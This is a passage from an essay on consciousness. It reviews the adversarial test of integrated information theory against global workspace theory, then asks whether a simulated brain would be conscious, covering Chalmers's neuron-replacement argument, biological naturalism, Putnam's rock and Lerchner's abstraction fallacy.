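| **How long the activity lasts** | As long as the picture is visible | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Some sites at the back stayed active throughout, while the prefrontal cortex responded only to the appearance |
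| **Which areas synchronise** | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognise the picture, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory |

The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, because according to the theory, connections within this network determine what we experience. The data also showed no lasting trace of the direction a face was turned, although people presumably saw it the whole time. Even the evidence for the successful prediction about duration came from just 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back.

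The worst result for the workspace theory was the missing second burst of activity when a picture vanished. The viewer's experience changes at that moment, so the theory predicts that the brain will broadcast the change. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although many responded strongly when the same picture appeared. The prefrontal cortex also carried no information about which particular face or object a person was looking at.

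Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the back of the cortex seemed to be enough for the experiences in the experiment, and that very few electrodes had been in the right place to detect the synchrony. The second point is fair, since only 12 of the electrodes in the connectivity analysis were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists suggested that people's minds may already have wandered from an irrelevant picture by the time it vanished, leaving little to broadcast. This is possible, but the theorists had agreed to the prediction beforehand. They could also point to an exploratory analysis with a different measure, which did find brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognise faces and objects. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the problem lies as much in what researchers can measure as in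 the theories.

The experiment tested each theory's predictions about where and when activity occurs, because nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist could therefore give up the prediction about location and keep the central idea. Partly for this reason, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience in September 2023, after the team announced its first results. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues describe plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single neurons (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

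The first results also settled a bet that Christof Koch made with Chalmers in 1998. Koch had wagered a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and he conceded in June 2023. But even if one theory had passed every test, the results would have shown only which brain activity accompanies seeing a face. A supporter of psychophysical laws could accept the winning theory as a first version of such a law.

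### Why orange lies between red and yellow

The most promising work on gradually closing the gap is about why experiences have their particular features, rather than why experience exists. In 2016 the neuroscientist Anil Seth named this the "real problem" of consciousness, which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of processes in the brain and body. Unlike Chalmers's easy problems, it covers what experiences are like as well as what people do.

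Colour is the clearest example. Almost everyone agrees that orange lies between red and yellow, and that no colour lies between red and green in the same way. Suppose the brain represents each hue with two numbers, one for how reddish or greenish it is and one for how yellowish or bluish. Red is then (1, 0), green is (−1, 0), yellow is (0, 1) and orange is about (0.7, 0.7). Orange is 0.76 from both red and yellow, which are 1.41 apart. A colour cannot be reddish and greenish at once, because the same number would have to be both positive and negative. If people's judgments depend on these two numbers, they will say that orange resembles both red and yellow and that nothing looks reddish green.

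Experiments can test whether the brain contains such a code. Cells between the eye and the cortex compare signals from different cones, but they respond most strongly to colours other than pure red, green, yellow and blue. In 2009 Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger showed eight hues to people in a scanner. The researchers could identify the hue most accurately from activity in the primary visual cortex. But similar hues produced similar patterns of activity only in later areas, especially V4. There the patterns formed a circle in the same order as the colours, matching the structure that people report.

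Researchers can compare people in the same way. Genji Kawakita and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to rate how similar pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours. They then used a computer to match one group's ratings to another's from the pattern of similarities alone, with no colour labels. This method matched groups with typical colour vision to each other very well, usually pairing one group's red with the other's red, but it could not match them to people with colour blindness.

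Seth applies the same approach to other features of experience. A coffee cup looks solid, with a back we cannot see, and Seth attributes this to the brain's predictions of how the image would change if we moved. A mood has no front or back, but it feels good or bad, which Seth explains by linking moods to predictions that keep the body healthy. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Seth co-wrote, uses the term "mapping problem" for the general task of finding out which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. People can work on this without agreeing about why the two go together.

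Critics accept most of these results but deny that they narrow the gap. Chalmers proposed in 1995 that the structure of experience mirrors the structure of the information that the brain uses to guide behaviour, and colour was one of his examples. He thought this principle linked brain processes to experience but could not be derived from physics. Someone who believes in psychophysical laws therefore expects V4 to match the colour circle as much as a physicalist does, so the match doesn't favour either view.

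Another difficulty is that structure is easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, in reply to Russell, that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have any structure. If we can group neurons however we like, some grouping will match the colour circle even in a brain that sees nothing. Researchers can avoid this by counting only patterns that affect what the brain does next. But the paint shop's colour meter also uses such patterns, so they would still have to explain why the structure comes with experience in V4 and not in the meter.

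Seth answers that the demand for a further explanation may fade, as it did for life. Chalmers's reply to Dennett's comparison with vitalism applies here too. But Seth's version has an advantage over Dennett's, because the structural work starts from how experiences seem to people and does not require them to deny that anything is left to explain. This work has explained some facts that look like facts about experience, such as the absence of a reddish green. Illusionists would consider consciousness explained once we could fully explain why people describe their experiences as they do.

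For others, it would leave Levine's question about the hydraulic aliens unanswered. If their valves had the same pattern of similarities as the cells in V4, we could conclude that, if they see colours at all, orange looks to them like a colour between red and yellow. But we still couldn't work out from the pattern whether they see anything.

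## Simulating a brain: whether it would be conscious and what it would explain

Today's brain models leave out a great deal, and nobody can properly check the larger ones. Suppose both problems were solved, and a computer could simulate the brain of a woman named Ruth as precisely as anyone wanted, down to the ions in every cell. The model receives signals from a simulated body in a simulated kitchen, and when a tomato comes into view, it says the tomato looks red, as Ruth would.

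Whether this model would have experiences is a different question from whether it would explain them. A good simulation of a storm explains a lot about storms without producing any rain. Conversely, Ruth's own brain is conscious, but having it has not enabled her to explain why.

### Storms and calculators

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched", and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to understand anything. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes his view that "only a machine could think", since the brain is itself a special kind of machine. But he denied that running a program could be enough for thought, whatever machine runs it.

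The reply that a simulated storm drenches the simulated people in its path does not settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. Everyone agrees that the simulated Ruth has simulated headaches, but the question is whether any of them hurt.

A better reply is that some things really happen when a computer simulates them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the example of a program that imitates the logic gates of a desktop calculator. If someone types in 2 + 2, the program really adds the numbers and returns 4. Money in a bank's computer is also real money, but a simulated meal can't feed anyone. A simulation of addition carries out the steps that make up addition, while a simulation of a storm leaves out the moving air and water that make up a storm.

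Computational functionalism holds that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware, so it treats consciousness like addition. The right computation usually includes the intermediate steps as well as the answers. An enormous table listing a reply to every possible remark could match everything Ruth says without doing any of her thinking, and few functionalists would expect it to feel anything. If consciousness instead depends on the chemistry of nerve cells, it is more like a storm. Searle's example illustrates this second view but gives no reason to prefer it, since a functionalist can also accept that simulated rain gets nobody wet.

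Someone can also accept functionalism and still doubt that the model would be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) separates objections to functionalism from objections to digital consciousness, because people often confuse the two. For example, if the brain's computation depended on continuously varying quantities, a digital computer could only approximate it. In Ruth's case, the approximation can be as close as anyone wants, so most of the dispute about her model is about functionalism itself.

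### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers thinks that physics cannot explain consciousness, yet he is also responsible for the best-known argument that a simulated brain would have it. In the story he told in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron would have. Applied to Ruth, the argument runs as follows:

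1. At the end of the process, Ruth's brain is entirely silicon but has the same functional organisation. Its parts affect each other and her behaviour just as the neurons did.
2. If the silicon Ruth felt nothing, her experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded along the way.
3. It would not stop suddenly, because then one neuron out of some 86 billion would make the difference between normal experience and none.
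4. It would not fade either. If it did, a tomato might look faintly pink to Ruth halfway through while she sincerely insisted that it was bright red. She would be attentive and reasonable, yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing.
5. So the silicon Ruth has experiences.

To argue that the silicon Ruth would have the same experiences as the original, Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of Ruth's visual circuits next to the biological ones, with a switch between them. If the chips made tomatoes look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make a tomato look red, then blue, then red again to her. She could not notice, because noticing would change what she says and does, and both circuits produce the same behaviour. Chalmers finds this too hard to believe, and concludes that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences.

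This conclusion is compatible with his argument about zombies. As Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the conclusion concerns only what the laws of nature allow, and a functional copy of Ruth might feel nothing in a world with different laws.

A silicon brain still has one chip for each neuron, whereas a conventional computer stores numbers for all the neurons and processes them with far fewer processors. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers addresses this difference with another series of small steps. He imagines a tiny demon that takes over the work of two neighbouring chips, recording their states on slips of paper, and then takes over more chips until it does the work of them all. If each step preserves experience, so does the whole series, and the demon with its slips of paper is much like a processor with a memory.

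The most serious objection is to the fourth premise. We normally believe people who tell us how a tomato looks to them, but the surgeons chose chips that would make Ruth say "bright red" whatever she experienced. Someone who doubts the word of the fully silicon Ruth has the same reason to doubt her halfway through, and need not be surprised if she is wrong. Chalmers can reply that her mistake would be unlike any we know of. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, for example, but their thinking is impaired in ways that hers is not. That is fair, although nobody has had half their neurons replaced, so we have little idea which mistakes to expect.

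Mogensen offers another way to resist the argument. If consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole, Ruth might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious for part of the operation. In that case, she need not be having a faint pink experience and misjudging it.

After both replies, the functionalist still has a good argument, but not a proof. Anyone who denies that silicon can be conscious has to accept something strange about Ruth during the operation, and a person with an independent theory of consciousness may be willing to accept it.

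### A theory on which the hardware matters

Supporters of integrated information theory deny that a brain simulation on a conventional computer would be conscious. Their theory identifies consciousness with a system's power to influence its own states as a whole, so they examine the computer's physical parts and disregard the program. In a brain, two neurons that excite each other do so directly, while billions of others are also active. In a conventional computer, numbers in memory stand for these neurons. One number affects another only when a processor fetches it, does some arithmetic and writes back the result, and the same processor then does this for other numbers.

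For this reason, *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that a computer would probably break up into many parts with little structure of their own, rather than form a single causal whole. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch wrote that digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

Nobody can do the calculation for a brain, so the theorists use tiny examples. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three circuits that could each run a tollbooth by counting eight coins before opening the gate. They do the same job, but according to the theory, they have different structures of cause and effect. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues programmed a simple computer to simulate a small network of on-off units. The computer reproduced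 what the network did, but its causal structure was completely different.

According to the same theory, a silicon brain with the right physical connections would be conscious. Two machines could therefore run the same model of Ruth and say the same things about the tomato, though only one of them consciously saw it. Shanahan (2015) criticises this conclusion in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, using a replacement argument like Chalmers's. If surgeons gradually rerouted the signals between Ruth's chips through a central computer, the theory implies that her experience would eventually collapse, even though she would still praise the tomato's colour.

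Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, question how integrated information theorists divide a computer into units. The theory is supposed to describe a system from its own perspective, but treating pieces of hardware as the units is a choice made from outside. Combinations of those pieces might capture the computer's organisation better. The verdict that a simulated brain isn't conscious also depends on the theory's exclusion postulate, which allows consciousness only at the scale of description where the system is most integrated. Without this postulate, the model might be conscious at the scale of its simulated neurons, regardless of what the transistors were doing.

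Neither point refutes the theory, but they show that what it implies about computers depends on assumptions nobody has tested on computers. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that more sophisticated machines will not settle the matter, and that we should ask which theory best explains human consciousness. That seems right. The theory's results with human volunteers are mixed, so they are not yet a strong reason to trust it about machines.

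### Does experience need a living body?

Other researchers think consciousness may require life, which a computer lacks. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the possibility that consciousness depends on processes that keep an organism alive, such as metabolism and bodily regulation. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and argue that nothing matters to a computer. Food matters to an animal because it will die if it doesn't eat, whereas engineers decide what counts as success for a robot.

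Bishop and Nasuto also point out that metabolism takes part in the brain's signalling. Neurons get their energy from a molecule called ATP and use most of it to run the pumps that keep them ready to fire. They also release ATP into their surroundings, where it breaks down into adenosine, which mostly makes neurons fire less. A neuron's response therefore depends partly on how active it and its neighbours have been.

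A replacement chip would have to reproduce all this, which makes the surgeons' job much harder. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about artificial hearts in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). A real heart releases hormones as well as pumping blood, and a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical signals may leave out just as much. But if the missing chemistry affects what Ruth says and does, the chips do not satisfy Chalmers's first premise, and the surgeons need better chips. If it doesn't, Ruth will still sincerely insist halfway through the replacement that the tomato looks bright red, and Lerchner does not say what she would be experiencing.

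The model of Ruth's brain includes the chemistry of ATP, so it acts tired and hungry at the right times. Defenders of the biological view can answer that simulated metabolism burns no sugar. This is true, but it rules out consciousness only if consciousness is like a storm, which a simulation can describe but not produce. They can also say that every conscious being we know of is alive. But Ruth is still alive when anaesthesia makes her unconscious, so being alive is not enough, and something about how her brain is organised must also matter. We don't know whether the same organisation could produce consciousness in something that was never alive.

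Nasuto and colleagues built a robot controlled by living rat neurons in a dish. Bishop and Nasuto report that it showed no sign of understanding, and conclude that brain tissue isn't enough without a whole living body. The experiment doesn't favour their view over functionalism, because a dish of neurons also lacks the organisation of a rat's brain.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further than Seth. They hold that experience is the basic stuff of reality, and that a living, self-maintaining body is necessarily what an individual subject looks like from the outside. They use "consciousness" to mean the process of living, which continues in dreamless sleep. If a machine felt something without being alive, they say, we would need another word for it. Even with another word, we would still want to know whether there was something it was like to be the machine.

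### Could a rock run the same program?

Functionalism also faces an objection that doesn't depend on biology. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple type, and Searle later said that the wall behind him was running a word processor. If rocks and walls run every program, including Ruth's, running that program can hardly be what makes her conscious.

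The argument depends on a labelling trick. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B and A. A rock warming in the sun is never in exactly the same state twice, so we can call its states at three successive moments p₁, p₂ and p₃. If A means "p₁ or p₃" and B means "p₂", the rock also goes through A, B and A. With a long enough list of labels, it would go through the same sequence of states as Ruth's model.

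Chalmers answered in 1996 that a program also specifies what would happen if the machine were in a different state or received a different input, and that the list of labels doesn't cover those cases. Carroll and Parola's test for a coarse-graining also includes states that never occurred. For every relevant state, letting the object change and then applying the labels must give the same result as applying the labels and then running the program.

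Even this is not strict enough, because, as Chalmers noticed, an object with a reliable clock and a dial could still count as running any program that takes no input. Each setting of the dial starts a separate sequence of states, which can be labelled to match the program's. He therefore also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object. If the program's state has 100 parts, each with ten possible values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the parts of the object must affect each other in the right way in all of them. The parts of a computer do this, but we have no reason to think that the parts of a rock do.

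This answer relies on what would have happened in other circumstances, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin had already pointed out a problem with such reliance in 1989. Some of the machinery in Ruth's computer may stand idle all evening, ready for inputs that never come. Disconnecting it would change nothing that actually happened, but the computer would no longer satisfy Chalmers's conditions. It is hard to believe that idle parts could make the difference between seeing red and seeing nothing. Kanai and Ma reply that only parts active in producing the present state count, such as a memory register that the computer reads and rewrites at every step. This excludes idle machinery, but it also means that the parts that matter may change from one moment to the next.

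### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Lerchner revived this line of attack in March 2026, mainly against the idea that AI systems could be conscious. Putnam and Searle had argued that computation is too easy to find. Lerchner tries to show that it cannot exist at all without somebody who is already conscious. The argument has five steps:

1. A physical process is a computation only if its continuously varying states have been sorted into a finite set of symbols, which Lerchner calls alphabetization.
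2. Physics does not determine how to sort them.
3. Only an agent with concepts can do the sorting, and concepts come from experience.
4. Computation therefore depends on an experiencing agent, the "mapmaker".
5. Since computation depends on experience, it cannot produce experience.

Lerchner concludes that functionalists have the order backwards. In Lerchner's view, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can they assign symbols to those concepts and compute. This allows that a machine might be conscious because of its physical make-up, but never because of the program it runs.

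To support the second step, Lerchner describes a device that passes through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key we choose, the series can stand for a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices. Logic gates are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for 1, this is an AND gate. If a high voltage stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same device is an OR gate.

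In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) accept that such labels are arbitrary. But relabeling cannot turn this gate into one that ignores an input, because anyone can change either input and see whether the output responds. Ma and Kanai therefore distinguish naming a system's states from grouping them by their effects. A naming "cannot be empirically wrong about the system", but a grouping can be wrong if it predicts effects that don't occur.

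Lerchner objects that the grouping is also the mapmaker's work. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. But if the next gate responds the same way to both, that is a fact about the gate. Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner by arguing that any class of physically different states is an abstraction, and that someone has to decide what belongs to it. By that standard, temperature would need a mapmaker too, since countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, yet ice melted at the same temperature before anyone could group those arrangements.

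The third step is also doubtful. Lerchner argues that a program may sort images by colour, but that its category "red" is only a cluster of data unless it is based on experiences of red. A functionalist would deny this, so Lerchner needs a reason that doesn't assume functionalism is false. The third step also matters less if the second fails, because the gates can affect each other without concepts.

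Even if Lerchner is right about all this and "computation" is only a description, a functionalist can say that experience depends on whatever organisation in the machine makes the description true. In the same way, stomachs digested food before there were physiologists to describe what they do. Ma and Kanai admit that some readers may not want to call this view computational functionalism, but it still implies that Ruth's model could be conscious.

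Lerchner also argues that real pain must have effects, whereas the meaning of a computer's symbols has none. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But the pores in Ruth's nerve cells also open because of a voltage, so Kim's problem arises again, for brains as much as for computers. If a physicalist solves it by identifying pain with a pattern of activity in the cells, a functionalist can identify it with a pattern that the computer shares.

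Lerchner is right that we can't infer experience from a program's labels or output. Experience may depend on a particular physical make-up, but that is a rival hypothesis to functionalism, and the analysis of computation does not establish it.

### Leibniz's mill

In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find only "pieces which push one against another" and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception could not come from mechanism.

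As it stands, the argument proves too much. A visitor to an enlarged glass of water would see molecules flying past but no whirlpool, and a visitor to a calculator would see switches but no addition, because both would be looking at the wrong scale. Ruth's model is much easier to investigate than the mill, because an investigator can average its states in any way she likes, stop it, rewind it and change one cell. She may have to run it to find out what it will say, but that doesn't prevent her from explaining the words afterwards.

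When the model says that the tomato looks red, she can follow the signals from the simulated eye to the simulated mouth. She can answer many other questions in a similar way, but some require more than the record of what the model does:

| Question | How the investigator could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the model say "red"? | Trace the signals that led to the word |
| What would it have said without its colour areas? | Switch them off and run the same moment again |
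| Why does it place orange between red and yellow? | Compare the patterns of activity for the three colours |
| Why does it insist that nobody could describe the look of red? | Find out which details its self-monitoring misses |
| Does it see anything? | Assume a principle about which systems have experiences |
| Does red look the same to it as to Ruth? | Assume a principle about which differences between systems affect experience |

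If the investigator used Chalmers's principle to answer the last two questions, she would conclude that the model sees the same red as Ruth. Under integrated information theory, a conventional computer sees almost nothing. The whole record would be compatible with both answers. Asking the model wouldn't help, because it would give Ruth's reply in either case, and the investigator already knows which signals produced that reply.

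If the argument from structure and dynamics is right, better averages would not fill the gap, because they would only reveal more structure and dynamics. This is a stronger version of Leibniz's point that doesn't depend on the limited view of the visitor to his mill. But if the investigator merely lacks a concept, a model she can stop, alter and rerun would be an excellent place to look for it.

### If we knew that the model was conscious

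Suppose we somehow learned that the model experienced red while running on a conventional computer. This would refute integrated information theory's claim that such machines are not conscious, along with any view that consciousness requires a living body, cells or metabolism. We would also have to take the model's suffering seriously.

We would still not know why any process in the computer felt like something. Ruth already knows of one conscious physical system, her own brain, and a second with the same organisation would raise the same question. Chalmers expects the model to be conscious because of a psychophysical law that links experience to functional organisation, and no one could deduce that law from the code. Kanai and Ma prove that if a conscious property depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, any system with the same organisation has that property too. They say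 that this follows almost immediately from their definitions and does not address the hard problem.

The model would allow experiments that nobody could perform on Ruth. Researchers could remove parts of it one at a time until they had the smallest version that still produced reports of seeing red. This might suggest a simple psychophysical law, but the researchers would be relying on those reports, and they would get the same results if experience faded before the reports did.

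An unconscious model could be just as informative. If integrated information theory is correct, a conventional computer would feel almost nothing while it simulated Ruth. But someone with unlimited time could use the simulation to work out the causal structure of Ruth's real brain, and then use the theory to determine what she experiences. That explanation would need the theory's principles as well as the simulation.

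An illusionist such as Frankish would need only the first four rows of the table, because the model contains every cause of Ruth's conviction that she has felt qualities. But a complete list of signals would be as poor an explanation as the atomic account of Putnam's peg, so the investigator would have to find the few features of Ruth's self-monitoring that produce the conviction. Once the investigator had found them and shown that changing them changed the model's beliefs about its experiences, the illusionist would consider Ruth's consciousness completely explained. Chalmers could accept all these results and reply that they explain why Ruth says the tomato looks red, but not why it looks any way to her at all.
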